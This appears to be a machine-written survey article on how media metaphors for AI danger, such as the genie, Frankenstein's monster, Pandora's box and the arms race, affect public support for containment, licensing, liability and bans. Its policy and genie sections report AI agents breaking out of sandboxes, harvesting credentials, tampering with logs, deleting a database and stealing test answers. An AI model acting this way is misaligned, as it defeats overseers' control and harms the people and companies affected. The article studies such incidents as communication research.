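# How media metaphors for AI danger affect support for safety policies

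## Metaphors, frames and the safety policies in dispute

Media metaphors for AI danger are figures of speech that describe artificial intelligence as an older, more familiar threat. News stories call it a genie, a Frankenstein's monster or a Pandora's box, call its development an arms race, and describe remedies as leashes, handcuffs and guardrails. Researchers in communication, psychology and political science study whether this wording changes what audiences want governments and companies to do about AI. The options range from cutting systems off from the internet to banning some of them. During 2026, most of these ideas gained a real case that people could support or oppose.

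### How a metaphor carries a conclusion

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, so that people apply what they know about the second to the first. One metaphor for AI is the genie, which in the popular tale is a spirit of enormous power shut in a lamp or a bottle. It grants wishes to whoever lets it out, but so literally that the wisher often regrets them. A reader who has never heard of a neural network can match each part of the tale to something in AI. The spirit's power stands for what a very capable system could do, and the bottle for the closed-off computers on which a company tests a model. The wish that goes wrong stands for an old worry among AI safety researchers that a system will do exactly what its instructions specify, or what its training rewarded, and miss what people meant.

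Comparing AI to a genie suggests conclusions, which linguists call entailments. The bottle suggests keeping AI contained. The badly granted wish suggests wording requests more carefully, which is advice to engineers and users and needs no law. The proverb that nobody can put the genie back in the bottle can support either strict control before release or resignation after it. The tale also differs from AI in many ways. Nobody manufactures a genie, so there is no company to sue or license, and there is only one genie, whereas anyone who holds a model's files can copy them. The policy a reader takes from the word "genie" depends a good deal on which part of the story they have in mind.

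Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, has collected 55 terms that people apply to AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*. He calls analogies and metaphors "communicated framings", which liken AI to something else and so suggest how to respond to it. Each emphasizes some features of AI and hides others. "Black box" implies that nobody can see how a system works, while "organism" implies that people can discover and explain how it develops and works. Maas doubts that regulators and courts can do without such comparisons, and he asks them to check what each one leaves out.

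### Frames with and without a metaphor

"Frame" is a broader term than "metaphor". Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make ..." in a text, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. The selection promotes up to four things: a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame, under which American journalists picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and endorsed American support for the other side. A story about runaway AI may define the problem vividly but offer no remedy, leaving readers largely to supply their own policy.

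In 1987, William Gamson and Andre Modigliani defined a frame as "a central organizing idea or story line" that gives meaning to unfolding events and suggests what a controversy is about. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) quotes this definition alongside Entman's. Gamson and Modigliani emphasize the story that holds a text together, while Entman emphasizes what a writer selects and omits. Entman's definition is more useful for studying policy support because it includes remedies.

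An emphasis frame stresses some facts or arguments over others, and it may contain no metaphor. Entman cites a survey example from the political scientists Paul Sniderman, Richard Brody and Philip Tetlock, in which neither version of the question used a metaphor for AIDS. A majority of the public supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, but a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

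A well-known experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky changed the wording of a choice but kept the facts the same. Participants read that a disease threatened 600 people, and 72 percent preferred a program that would save 200 of them for certain to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everybody. Only 22 percent chose the same program when the researchers described it as one in which 400 people would die. A clean test of a metaphor would compare two copies of the same report about AI, one with "genie" and the other with a plain word in its place, but few studies of AI messages come close to this.

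The term "Pandora's box frame" makes it easy to confuse metaphors with emphasis frames. Researchers use it, or the alternatives "Frankenstein's monster" and "runaway science", for coverage that shows a technology as out of control and heading for disaster. Bingaman and colleagues tested this frame with a sentence stating that, in some people's view, AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". The sentence doesn't mention Pandora's box or a monster. It is an emphasis frame despite its metaphorical name, so any effect it has on readers is the effect of a plain warning.

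### Six policies and their cases in 2026

Containment policies restrict AI systems by isolating them from networks, limiting access, and providing powers to shut them down. OpenAI imposed a strong form of containment on itself in the autumn of 2026. In September, an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed on October 1. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access and will continue to do so until safeguards improve enough to justify a connection. Its engineers must design limits that hold even against an AI agent's sustained attempts to get past them.

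OpenAI also had its strongest models attack its training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to seal a program in) and new paths to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes this kind of containment as the safeguard for the research stage. For models already in use, the company relies on monitoring and protections against misuse.

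Licensing is a requirement to get official permission before training or releasing a system. Whether the United States now has such a requirement is disputed. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework for developers of frontier models and ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, also found no mandatory license in the order itself, but objected that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

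Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and the public lost access to them. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. In August it reportedly finalized the framework and declined to publish it.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank, calls the result licensing in all but name in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Dean Ball independently reached the same conclusion in June in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). In October, Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covers. He wants Congress to write the power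 to restrict models into law, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts, and he names two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. In an opinion poll, the word "licensing" would cover both his proposal and the present arrangement.

Liability rules make developers or users pay for harm after it happens. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Bonta alleges that about 700 autonomous AI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but publicly disclosed only 27 cases. He is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation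 by each defendant, restitution, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants court orders to stop the practices, so a suit about past harm could lead to court-ordered containment. OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem facing "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Bonta relied on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. Product law would probably have fitted badly, since the agents were part of an internal experiment and no customer had bought them. According to The Regulatory Review, Maas warns that the word "product" can divert attention from risks that arise during development.

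The announcement and coverage of the lawsuit used figures of speech from the first day. The California Attorney General's Office announced it in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), and The Straits Times wrote that the agents "went rogue". The headline of Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) uses a legal term that reads like an insult. Anyone who followed the story took in the allegations and the imagery together, so a poll taken afterwards could not separate their effects.

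A ban is a prohibition or pause on building some or all AI systems. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on November 30 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic would go much further and stop training the most powerful new models entirely. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismisses Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups cannot. "Pause" can therefore mean a wait of three months or an indefinite stop, and if a survey question doesn't specify the length, each respondent has to assume one.

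The arms race metaphor suggests two more, opposing policies. One is to develop AI faster. Trump has promised "to do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", a promise the Center for American Progress quotes in arguing against his administration's later restrictions. The same reasoning is used against licensing. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says that limits on model releases threaten to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. Revell's *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (2026) reports that critics of regulation voiced similar fears in September.

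Rivals in an arms race can also agree to arms control, which limits what each of them builds. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the call. VandeHei and Allen report that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want shared limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass people, with labs proving their safeguards before they cross each new threshold. So someone who accepts that AI is an arms race could favor either acceleration or a treaty.

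### How a survey experiment works

A frame that researchers find in a text may not affect its readers. Entman warned that salience depends on the reader as well as the text, and that a committed civil libertarian might reject mandatory AIDS testing however the pollster words the question. To test whether wording changes people's answers, researchers use survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and prior fear of AI, so researchers can attribute differences in their answers to the texts.

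Bingaman and colleagues did this in March 2020 with 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a short definition of AI. A control group read no further claim about it. Other participants read the Pandora's box sentence, a sentence that AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems", or both. The researchers also varied pictures. Everyone then rated their support, from 0 to 4, for developing AI, for public funding of AI research and for banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the scores on the ban and averaged the three answers.

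People who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, and those who read the fearful one averaged 2.41. Researchers judge whether such a gap is large by computing an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. The spread here was about 0.92.

d = (2.59 − 2.41) / 0.92 ≈ 0.2

The paper reports a d of 0.17, slightly less than these rounded figures give, and researchers usually call an effect of about 0.2 small. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more favorable to AI than a randomly chosen reader of the fearful one about 55 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The control group averaged 2.50, and neither the hopeful nor the fearful group differed from it by more than chance could easily explain. Bingaman and colleagues therefore found a gap between the hopeful and fearful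 messages, but no clear evidence that the fearful one lowers support on its own.

### Fear, regulation and the choice of policy

Studies often do not separate whether a metaphor makes people more afraid of AI, whether it raises support for regulation in general, and whether it changes which policy they prefer. The answers can differ. For example, a person may finish a Frankenstein story more frightened of AI and still expect the government to make matters worse.

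To detect whether a metaphor steers readers toward a particular policy, researchers have to ask about at least two policies. If an article comparing AI to a genie raised support for containment, licensing and liability alike from 60 to 65 percent, it would have increased support for regulation in general without changing how the policies rank. If only support for containment rose, the article would have steered readers toward that policy. It also helps to make people choose, as psychologists did when they described crime as a beast or a virus and asked readers what a city should do about it.

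The average that Bingaman and colleagues used cannot show whether a frame steers people toward a particular policy. It combines answers about development, funding and a ban, so a lower score after the fearful sentence could come from people who want less public money for AI research or from people who want the technology outlawed. The survey items behind it also did not mention containment, licensing or liability.

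## What each metaphor implies about policy

Researchers testing whether a metaphor makes people more likely to support a policy must name the policy before collecting any answers. Otherwise, almost any result could seem to confirm the effect, because each popular metaphor for AI fits several policies. One way to make predictions is to take each part of a metaphor and ask what a reader who took the comparison seriously would want from a government. Opinion columnists are helpful because they usually state the lesson they draw from a metaphor, while a news reporter may write "genie" or "monster" in passing and leave the lesson to the reader.

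### Genies

In September 2026 the legal site Lawfare published *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026), an essay whose central metaphor for AI is the genie. Raghavan and Schneier count King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the golem of Prague as genie stories too, because in each a wish comes true exactly as worded and someone regrets it. They start from three incidents that year in which an AI system finished its task in a way its controllers never intended. An AI agent on a routine job deleted a company's database and its backups. An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into another company to steal the answers to a hacking test. Another agent got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

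Raghavan and Schneier compare people who give tasks to AI agents to Midas, who got what he asked for but came to grief because he could not list every restriction on his wish in advance. They imagine one agent that cuts a company's costs by canceling an essential emergency service, and another that clears a backlog of insurance claims by denying them all. A benchmark might score both as successes if it counts finished tasks without recording how the agent finished them. Raghavan and Schneier have proposed a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant.

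Raghavan and Schneier base their policy argument on the history of machines such as the tractor, the sewing machine and the industrial robot. They write that sellers presented each one as inevitable, and that "laws, unions, standards, courts, and public opinion" then shaped its design and use, usually after preventable damage. The list has room for liability, product standards and perhaps licensing, and they don't rank the items. In Entman's terms, the genie metaphor gives them a problem and its cause, but their remedies, such as unions, come from the comparison with farm and factory machinery. A reader who saw only the genie metaphor might expect them to ask for stronger containment.

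In *AIs are genies*, Berens also compares AI systems to genies, because he is tired of monsters. In the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films, he writes, machines are smarter than we are and have interests opposed to ours, which makes the films alien invasion stories with algorithms as the aliens. Genies are powerful too, but they are confined to lamps and rings, as AI systems are confined to hardware and software, and they mostly want to grant the wish and get on with their lives. He concludes that genie stories are about "successful and unsuccessful prompt engineering", the craft of wording instructions to an AI system. This implies that the remedy is for users to practice that craft.

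Two essays built on the genie metaphor disagree about whether better wording can solve the problem. Berens thinks being careful with wishes helps a lot. Raghavan and Schneier think no wording can be complete, because people rely on caveats they never say aloud, so they look for remedies outside the conversation between user and machine. Neither essay makes much use of the lamp, although Berens mentions that the genie hopes to escape from it.

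The saying that the genie is already out of the bottle supports resignation. Raghavan and Schneier reject that attitude. They say most people see AI as something like the weather, too vast to do much about, and they call the inevitability of earlier technologies an illusion. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology "prophets" who present a God-like AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe from it. Someone who accepted both claims would have a reason to leave safety to AI companies.

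The genie also has a master, and the main question in Battelle's *On AI* (2023) is whether conversational agents will work for "their corporate owners, or …us". That reading leads to rules about loyalty and control of data, and none of the usual survey questions on AI safety would measure support for them.

When Schneier reposted his and Raghavan's Lawfare essay on his blog, readers drew several of these conclusions within days. One commenter compared releasing a rogue AI to selling a fake lamp and promised the seller "some civil action". A second wanted Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics built into agents and said no amount of fixing the prompt would help. A third replied that Midas could easily have wished for only the rocks he touched to turn to gold, and suggested telling AI systems not to do things no reasonable person would want. A handful of comments on a security blog can't show how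 the public reads a metaphor, but these do show that readers of the same text can come away favoring liability, built-in constraints or better instructions.

The predicted effect therefore depends on which part of the genie story a text emphasizes. An article about a genie held in its lamp should raise support for containment more than support for licensing or liability. An article about a badly granted wish should build less support for containment and more for testing how agents behave or training their users. The phrase "the genie is out of the bottle" should lower people's confidence that any of these policies would work.

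### Frankenstein and his monster

Mary Shelley's 1818 novel *Frankenstein* has two characters to blame. Victor Frankenstein, a scientist, gives life to a creature, then recoils from it and abandons it. Lonely and mistreated, the creature turns on him. Writers still use the story often. In *AI's Frankenstein Moment*, Luzzi (2026) recommended the novel to readers of Time in November to help them understand and address AI.

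The older lesson of *Frankenstein* is that Victor should never have made the creature. Skidelsky (2023) wrote that people have come to read the story as a warning about the "danger (and folly)" of building machines that think like humans. If making the creature is the mistake, a ban follows fairly directly. Licensing would still allow such machines to be built, and compensation would come only after people had died. Victor himself abandons a second project. He agrees to make a companion for the creature, then destroys it unfinished because he fears what the pair might do. *We Know Better*, a post on the personal blog ericraza, draws a softer conclusion and calls for a pause to set up guardrails.

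Many recent columnists reject that lesson. In *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, Patricca (2026) writes that Victor's great failure "is not that he made a creature" but that he walked away from it. Greenbaum and Gerstein (2025) make the same argument in the Los Angeles Times, in *Can AI developers avoid Frankenstein’s fateful mistake?* They explicitly set the ban aside because companies are already building advanced systems, and the open question is what care to require of those companies.

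Greenbaum and Gerstein use the monster metaphor for a fairly modest danger, a chatbot that invents court cases. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 after 21 of the 23 case citations in a brief turned out to be AI fabrications, and they fear that undetected fabrications will enter legal databases, health sites and the training data of later models. They propose rules modelled on the regulation of medicines, with standards for training data, structured tests before release in fields such as law, medicine and finance, and monitoring afterwards. Regulators could pull a persistently faulty system from the market. Oversight would grow with a system's error rate, because Greenbaum and Gerstein worry that heavy paperwork would crush small companies.

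That is closer to licensing than to liability. Greenbaum and Gerstein propose no new liability rules, even though "the maker must answer for it" would seem to imply lawsuits. *Thoughts on 'Frankenstein,' AI and the perils of our unfinished creation*, a Chicago Tribune commentary by an emergency manager named McKinney, also treats the story as one of abandonment and proposes no new liability rules. McKinney asks for government regulation, transparency and stronger safeguards, and regrets the lack of a binding international treaty. A parent who must not abandon a child has duties from the day it is born, and a court award years later is a poor substitute for them. So the abandonment reading should raise support for continuing obligations on developers at least as much as for liability.

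Two humanities scholars at the University of New Mexico drew an even closer parallel between Frankenstein and a permit requirement. In 2014, according to Physics World, they imagined Victor submitting his plans to an institutional review board, the kind of panel whose approval American researchers need before experimenting on people or animals. They thought filling in the forms might have averted the tragedy by making him consider the consequences. Physics World liked this as a way to teach research ethics but thought it rested on a familiar misreading of the novel.

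Comparing AI to Frankenstein's monster can also draw attention away from the companies that build it. *Have we lost control over AI?* (Garzón, 2026) calls the monster "a convenient story, one that distracts us from the doctor". Garzón finds it odd that the leaders of AI companies have warned for years that their programs could wipe out humanity while the companies' share prices soared. He thinks the talk of extinction hides more ordinary risks, such as lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few private firms. If he is right, an article about the monster will make readers afraid of AI without making them want to hold anyone responsible, while an article about Victor Frankenstein will make them want to hold someone responsible without making them afraid. Researchers could test this with two versions of one article that differ only in which character they name.

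Monsters are also weak as a warning because they are make-believe. The headline of Welborn (2026), *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn’t Exist*, uses the metaphor to mock people who want controls. Raghavan and Schneier concede that genies are make-believe too, but argue that the old tales were warnings about human hubris. The monster metaphor may deepen the doubts of readers who already question whether AI is dangerous.

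### Pandora's box

Frampton (2026), in *Ignoring AI warning could be the death of us all*, retells the Greek myth of Pandora in the Winnipeg Free Press. Zeus gave Pandora a box and told her never to open it. She opened it out of curiosity, and hardship, pain and sorrow escaped into a world that never fully recovered. Frampton writes that the myth "sounds surprisingly like our own forays into artificial intelligence".

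A genie grants wishes, so people have some reason to want it out of the lamp on good terms. Opening Pandora's box has no benefit beyond satisfying curiosity, and there is no safe way to do it, so the metaphor most naturally implies a ban rather than a permit to open the box carefully. The news-summary site Improve the News presents the case against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) this way in *Open Letter Calls for Superintelligence Development Ban*: "This Pandora's box must be firmly kept shut before it is too late." The myth gives little guidance on liability, since Pandora could hardly pay for the damage and a reader could as easily blame Zeus, who gave her the box.

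Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers proposed such a ban on September 23, 2026, in a bill that would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. It would pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). A poll about the whole bill would be a poor test of the metaphor's effect, because a supporter might back it for the permanent ban, the temporary pause or the department.

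The rival reading of Pandora's box depends on whether the box is already open. In the myth it gets opened, so a writer who wants it kept shut has to persuade readers that the decisive moment still lies ahead. The caption to Frampton's column places that moment "before AI fully escapes from its box", which makes AI the thing inside and implies that it is partly out. People who believe the box is already open have little reason to support a ban, and may prefer help in coping with the consequences.

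### Races, arms races and nuclear weapons

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes Donald Trump telling the United Nations General Assembly in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". This frames AI development as a race with a prize for finishing first, so a license or a safety test looks like a handicap on one's own side.

"Race" and "arms race" are slightly different metaphors, although people use them interchangeably. Losing a race is survivable, and third place still has some value. *Hunting for AI metaphors*, a linguist's collection on Making Science Public, includes a description of the European Union as "struggling for a bronze medal" behind the United States and China. In an arms race, the loser may be at the winner's mercy. An arms race also has no finishing line, so the competitors can keep spending indefinitely unless they agree to stop.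 McKinney uses the phrase to call for such an agreement, complaining that the world has an arms race instead of "a Geneva Convention for algorithms".

Whether a reader favors speed or a treaty should depend on two beliefs that the race metaphor leaves open, which are how much winning is worth and whether the rival would keep its word. If the first country to build superintelligence gains everything, each side does best to race whatever its rival does, and would have reason to break a promise to stop. The Bangor Daily News headline *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence* (2026) instead describes a race with no prize, in which each side would rather stop if the other does too. Whether readers expect the rival to keep its word probably depends more on their trust in China or in international inspectors than on the media's wording.

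The "whoever wins, wins" version of the arms-race metaphor should raise support for faster development and lower it for domestic licensing. The "nobody wins" version should raise support for an international agreement. The phrase "arms race" alone could move some readers in each direction. Suppose 60 percent of people favor binding limits on AI companies, and an arms-race article raises that to 70 percent among half of its readers but lowers it to 50 percent among the rest. The average stays at 60 percent, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the metaphor has no effect.

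People who compare AI to nuclear weapons can be expected to favor a domestic ban and international treaties, rather than the licenses and inspections that a comparison with power stations suggests. The Sanders bill sets prison terms of up to 20 years, which Global News likens to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (*AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). Making Science Public quotes the AI researcher Stella Biderman, who calls the weapons analogy terrible. She argues that rules modeled on it would not stop people from building powerful systems and would shield technology companies from competition.

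### Cages, leashes, handcuffs, brakes and guardrails

Genie and monster metaphors describe the danger, while restraint metaphors describe the remedy. Writers often combine the two, as in Patricca's headline calling for reins on a Frankenstein monster. The effect of restraint metaphors is hard to test because readers who favor containment after a writer calls for a cage may simply be agreeing with the recommendation.

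The objects differ in how much movement they allow. A cage keeps the animal inside, so it fits strict containment, such as keeping a model off the internet. Engineers call a sealed test environment a "sandbox", a much friendlier image of an enclosure with the same purpose. A leash lets the animal out but ties it to a person, so it suits human oversight of systems already in use. It also implies that this person is liable if the animal bites. A commenter under Schneier's repost, writing as Clive Robinson, pointed out that a handler is responsible for a working animal's behavior, while nobody is responsible for a wild animal's. Robinson feared that AI, which has no agreed legal definition, would be classed as wild, leaving its creators with almost no liability. The leash metaphor may therefore raise support for liability as well as for control.

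Police handcuff people they consider dangerous or suspect of a crime. Applied to an AI system, the metaphor suggests that the system has intentions and has shown them, as does another Schneier reader's phrase about machines "breaking free of their digital chains". The policy it implies is again containment. But people also complain that rules handcuff an industry, which implies that the companies have done nothing wrong and that the rules should be lifted. A listener who hears "handcuffs on AI" can't always tell which meaning the speaker intends.

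The brake metaphor fits a pause or a slower pace better than a permanent ban, because the driver controls the brakes and expects to start moving again. It also raises doubts about the driver's sincerity. When Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause in 2023, Skidelsky asked whether "our contemporary Victor Frankensteins" really meant to tap the brakes or were jockeying for position.

Of these metaphors, "guardrails" implies the least restriction, because a guardrail does nothing to a car that stays in its lane, however fast it goes. That may help explain why people with very different views use the word. The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) pairs "stricter guardrails" with more oversight of AI. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) wants guardrails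 on the state, whose power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and, he argues, puts protected expression at risk. So the word can apply to an AI system, its maker or the officials who regulate the maker.

"Guardrails" may also have stopped working as a metaphor. Making Science Public uses the term "dead metaphors" for phrases such as "machine learning", which people no longer notice as figures of speech. If this has happened to "guardrails", readers will treat it as an ordinary synonym for safety rules. The prediction would then be that readers broadly support regulation without preferring one policy over another.

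### Whether regulators should do without metaphors

Sinha argues that the whole vocabulary of AI distorts people's understanding, misdirects public concern and "derail[s] legal and policy frameworks", and that good regulation requires dismantling this mythological language first. The problem began in 1955, when John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, largely to distinguish the project from cybernetics, then the dominant approach. People have measured software against human minds ever since, and terms borrowed from biology, such as "neural networks" that "learn", strengthened the habit.

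Sinha's best example is "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements. A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there but normally perceives the world well enough, so the word implies that a language model has a sound mind with an occasional lapse. Sinha replies that the model does the same thing, predicting plausible text, whether it is right or wrong. The word therefore suggests a policy of fixing individual errors, when an unreliable method calls for limits on where anyone may use it.

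Sinha makes a similar complaint about the July attack on Hugging Face, which reporters described with phrases such as "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency", but the argument is weaker here. In Sinha's own account, agents bypassed "internal sandbox barriers", "harvested leaked credentials" to reach another company's servers and tampered with logs. This version still uses several figures of speech and is still alarming, and nothing in it would make a reader less keen on containment. Sinha's preferred description of a language model, "text-prediction engine", also gives a regulator little information about what an agent can do after stealing a password.

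Sober descriptions of AI also imply policies. Daily Press' *AI companies must be held liable* (2026) starts from the premise that victims can sue when companies "create products that hurt people". Calling AI a product implies liability as the remedy, much as calling it a monster implies other remedies elsewhere. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reports that one of the so-called godfathers of AI wants it "approached like other critical technologies" such as medicine or aviation, where a regulator approves a drug or an aircraft before the public uses it. Of all these comparisons, this one most clearly supports licensing, which has no equivalent in the old tales.

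According to The Regulatory Review's summary, Maas holds that no such term is strictly right or wrong, and that policymakers should choose terms carefully based on the aspect of AI they want to regulate. This seems better than avoiding metaphors altogether. A regulator who did that would still have to call AI a product, a service or something else, and a different body of law applies to each. Sinha's criticism still applies to some terms, such as "hallucination", that lead people to false beliefs about how a system works. A regulator can drop those terms without avoiding all comparisons.

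Because "monster" and "product" each favor a policy, neither can serve as a neutral control in a survey experiment. If a researcher compares the two and finds a difference in support for liability, either word could have caused it. Adding a third version that uses only the term "AI system" would help separate their effects.

### Predictions

Each row of the table gives a hypothesis about how a metaphor changes readers' support for a policy, based on the metaphor's structure and how columnists have used it. A prediction is correct only if support for the named policy rises more than support for the others. If the predicted shift does not appear, researchers should check whether readers adopted the rival reading instead.

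| Metaphor | Feature stressed | Policy predicted | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | Great power, safe only inside the lamp | Containment | Users should word their wishes better; or it is already out and nothing will work |
| Frankenstein's monster | A creature nobody should have made | Ban | Monsters are fiction, so no rules are needed |
| Victor Frankenstein | A maker who walks away | Liability | Continuing duties, testing and monitoring, which are closer to licensing |
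| Pandora's box | Irreversible harm once the lid is off | Ban | The lid is already off, so adapt |
| Race | A prize for whoever finishes first | Faster development, fewer domestic rules | Nobody wins, so stop together |
| Arms race | Rivals who threaten each other without end | International agreement | Build faster than the rival |
| Nuclear weapons | Catastrophe from a single use | Ban at home, treaty abroad | Licenses, as for power stations; or rules that mainly protect large companies |
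| Cage | No movement outside the bars | Containment | Agreement with a stated remedy, with no effect of the image |
| Leash | A dangerous animal tied to a handler | Human oversight and shutdown powers | Liability for the handler |
| Handcuffs | A dangerous captive | Containment | Rules that hobble an innocent industry |
| Brakes | A driver who can slow down | Temporary pause | A tactic by companies that want to catch up |
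| Guardrails | A barrier at the edge of a fast road | Light regulation of any kind | Limits on the government |

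## How often the metaphors appear in news coverage

Predictions about metaphors matter more if people see those metaphors in the news. Researchers have often studied AI coverage with content analysis, which means coding texts by fixed rules and counting the results, but they have mostly counted topics, tone and frames. Several studies use "Pandora's box" and "Frankenstein's monster" as names for a category, and an article can belong to the category without containing either phrase. Few studies count the words themselves, and none seem to count mentions of genies, leashes or handcuffs.

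### How researchers code the news

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched two databases for articles that mentioned artificial intelligence in five American newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. They found 2,485, too many to read closely, so they drew a random sample of 399 that kept each newspaper's and each year's share of the total. The New York Times supplied more than half of the articles they found, so the results reflect its coverage more than that of the other four.

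Next, researchers write a codebook, which lists and defines what coders must look for. The codebook here included risks such as job losses, privacy, "run-away-train" and "Pandora's Box" (a risk that nobody can foresee). Three graduate students then separately coded the same 40 articles to check that they understood the definitions the same way. Their average agreement score was 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

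Simple percentages of agreement can mislead when coders look for something rare. Suppose two coders each find a genie in 10 of 100 articles, but only 5 of those articles are the same. They agree on 90 articles, the 5 that both marked and the 85 that neither did. But because both of them nearly always answer "no genie", they would agree on about 82 articles by luck (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). A statistic called Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

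κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These coders agree on 90 percent of the articles, but when one identifies a genie metaphor, the other disagrees half the time.

Chuan and colleagues found at least one benefit of AI in 53 percent of articles and at least one risk in 48 percent. The most common risks were the technology's shortcomings, job losses and privacy. Threat was the main topic of only 34 articles, about 9 percent. Journalists described runaway and unforeseeable risks more vaguely than misuse, job losses or privacy, which leaves readers with little information for choosing a policy against them.

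### Monsters and boxes as categories

The best-known figure for the Pandora's box frame comes from a master's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018). Obozintsev searched for items from 2007 to 2017 with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening, and coded a random tenth of them, 64 items from The New York Times, The Washington Post, USA Today and CNN. The Pandora's box frame appeared in 21 items, or 33 percent. A frame presenting AI as social progress appeared in 43, or 67 percent (the thesis misprints this as 57). She found no reliable difference between the outlets, but with only six CNN segments and eight USA Today articles, she was unlikely to detect one.

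The 33 percent figure is shaky. With a sample of 64, sampling error alone means the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 44 percent. A second coder also coded a fifth of the items, and the kappa for this frame was so low that Obozintsev warns the two coders' agreement may have been mostly luck.

Her coders looked for "a need for precaution or action in face of possible catastrophe" and for consequences out of control, so an article could count without mentioning a box or a monster. One of her examples is a USA Today article quoting Elon Musk's view that AI would be the most likely cause of a third world war. Because the definition includes a need for precaution, which is part of a remedy, the count can't be used to check whether frightening coverage tends to come with calls for policy. A call for precaution could itself have led a coder to tick the frame.

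Obozintsev also counted references to fictional AI, which is much closer to counting metaphors, and found them in nine of the 64 items (14 percent). Four mentioned the *Terminator* films, usually when discussing autonomous weapons, and three mentioned HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, when discussing machines that sound or think like people. Five of the nine also had the Pandora's box frame. But one was a cheerful Washington Post piece about film recommendations, "Movie Tips from Your Robot Overlords", which a simple search for "overlords" would have counted as a warning.

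*Where exactly between utopia and dystopia* (Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen, 2022) covers 1,039 articles on AI and automation published in The New York Times and The Washington Post between 1985 and 2020. One of its ten frames, "Frankenstein monster", includes articles that showed people as having already lost control of the technology. Articles that showed only a risk of losing control were classed as "Kasparov syndrome", after the chess champion who lost to a computer. Over the whole period, optimistic frames such as "Helping hand" were more prominent than the Frankenstein frame.

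Cools and colleagues found the Frankenstein frame especially often in articles about work, because machines taking people's jobs counted as a loss of control. Readers of those articles might want retraining or unemployment benefits, and containment or licensing would do little for them. Even a precise count of this frame would therefore overstate how often newspapers described the dangers that AI safety policies address.

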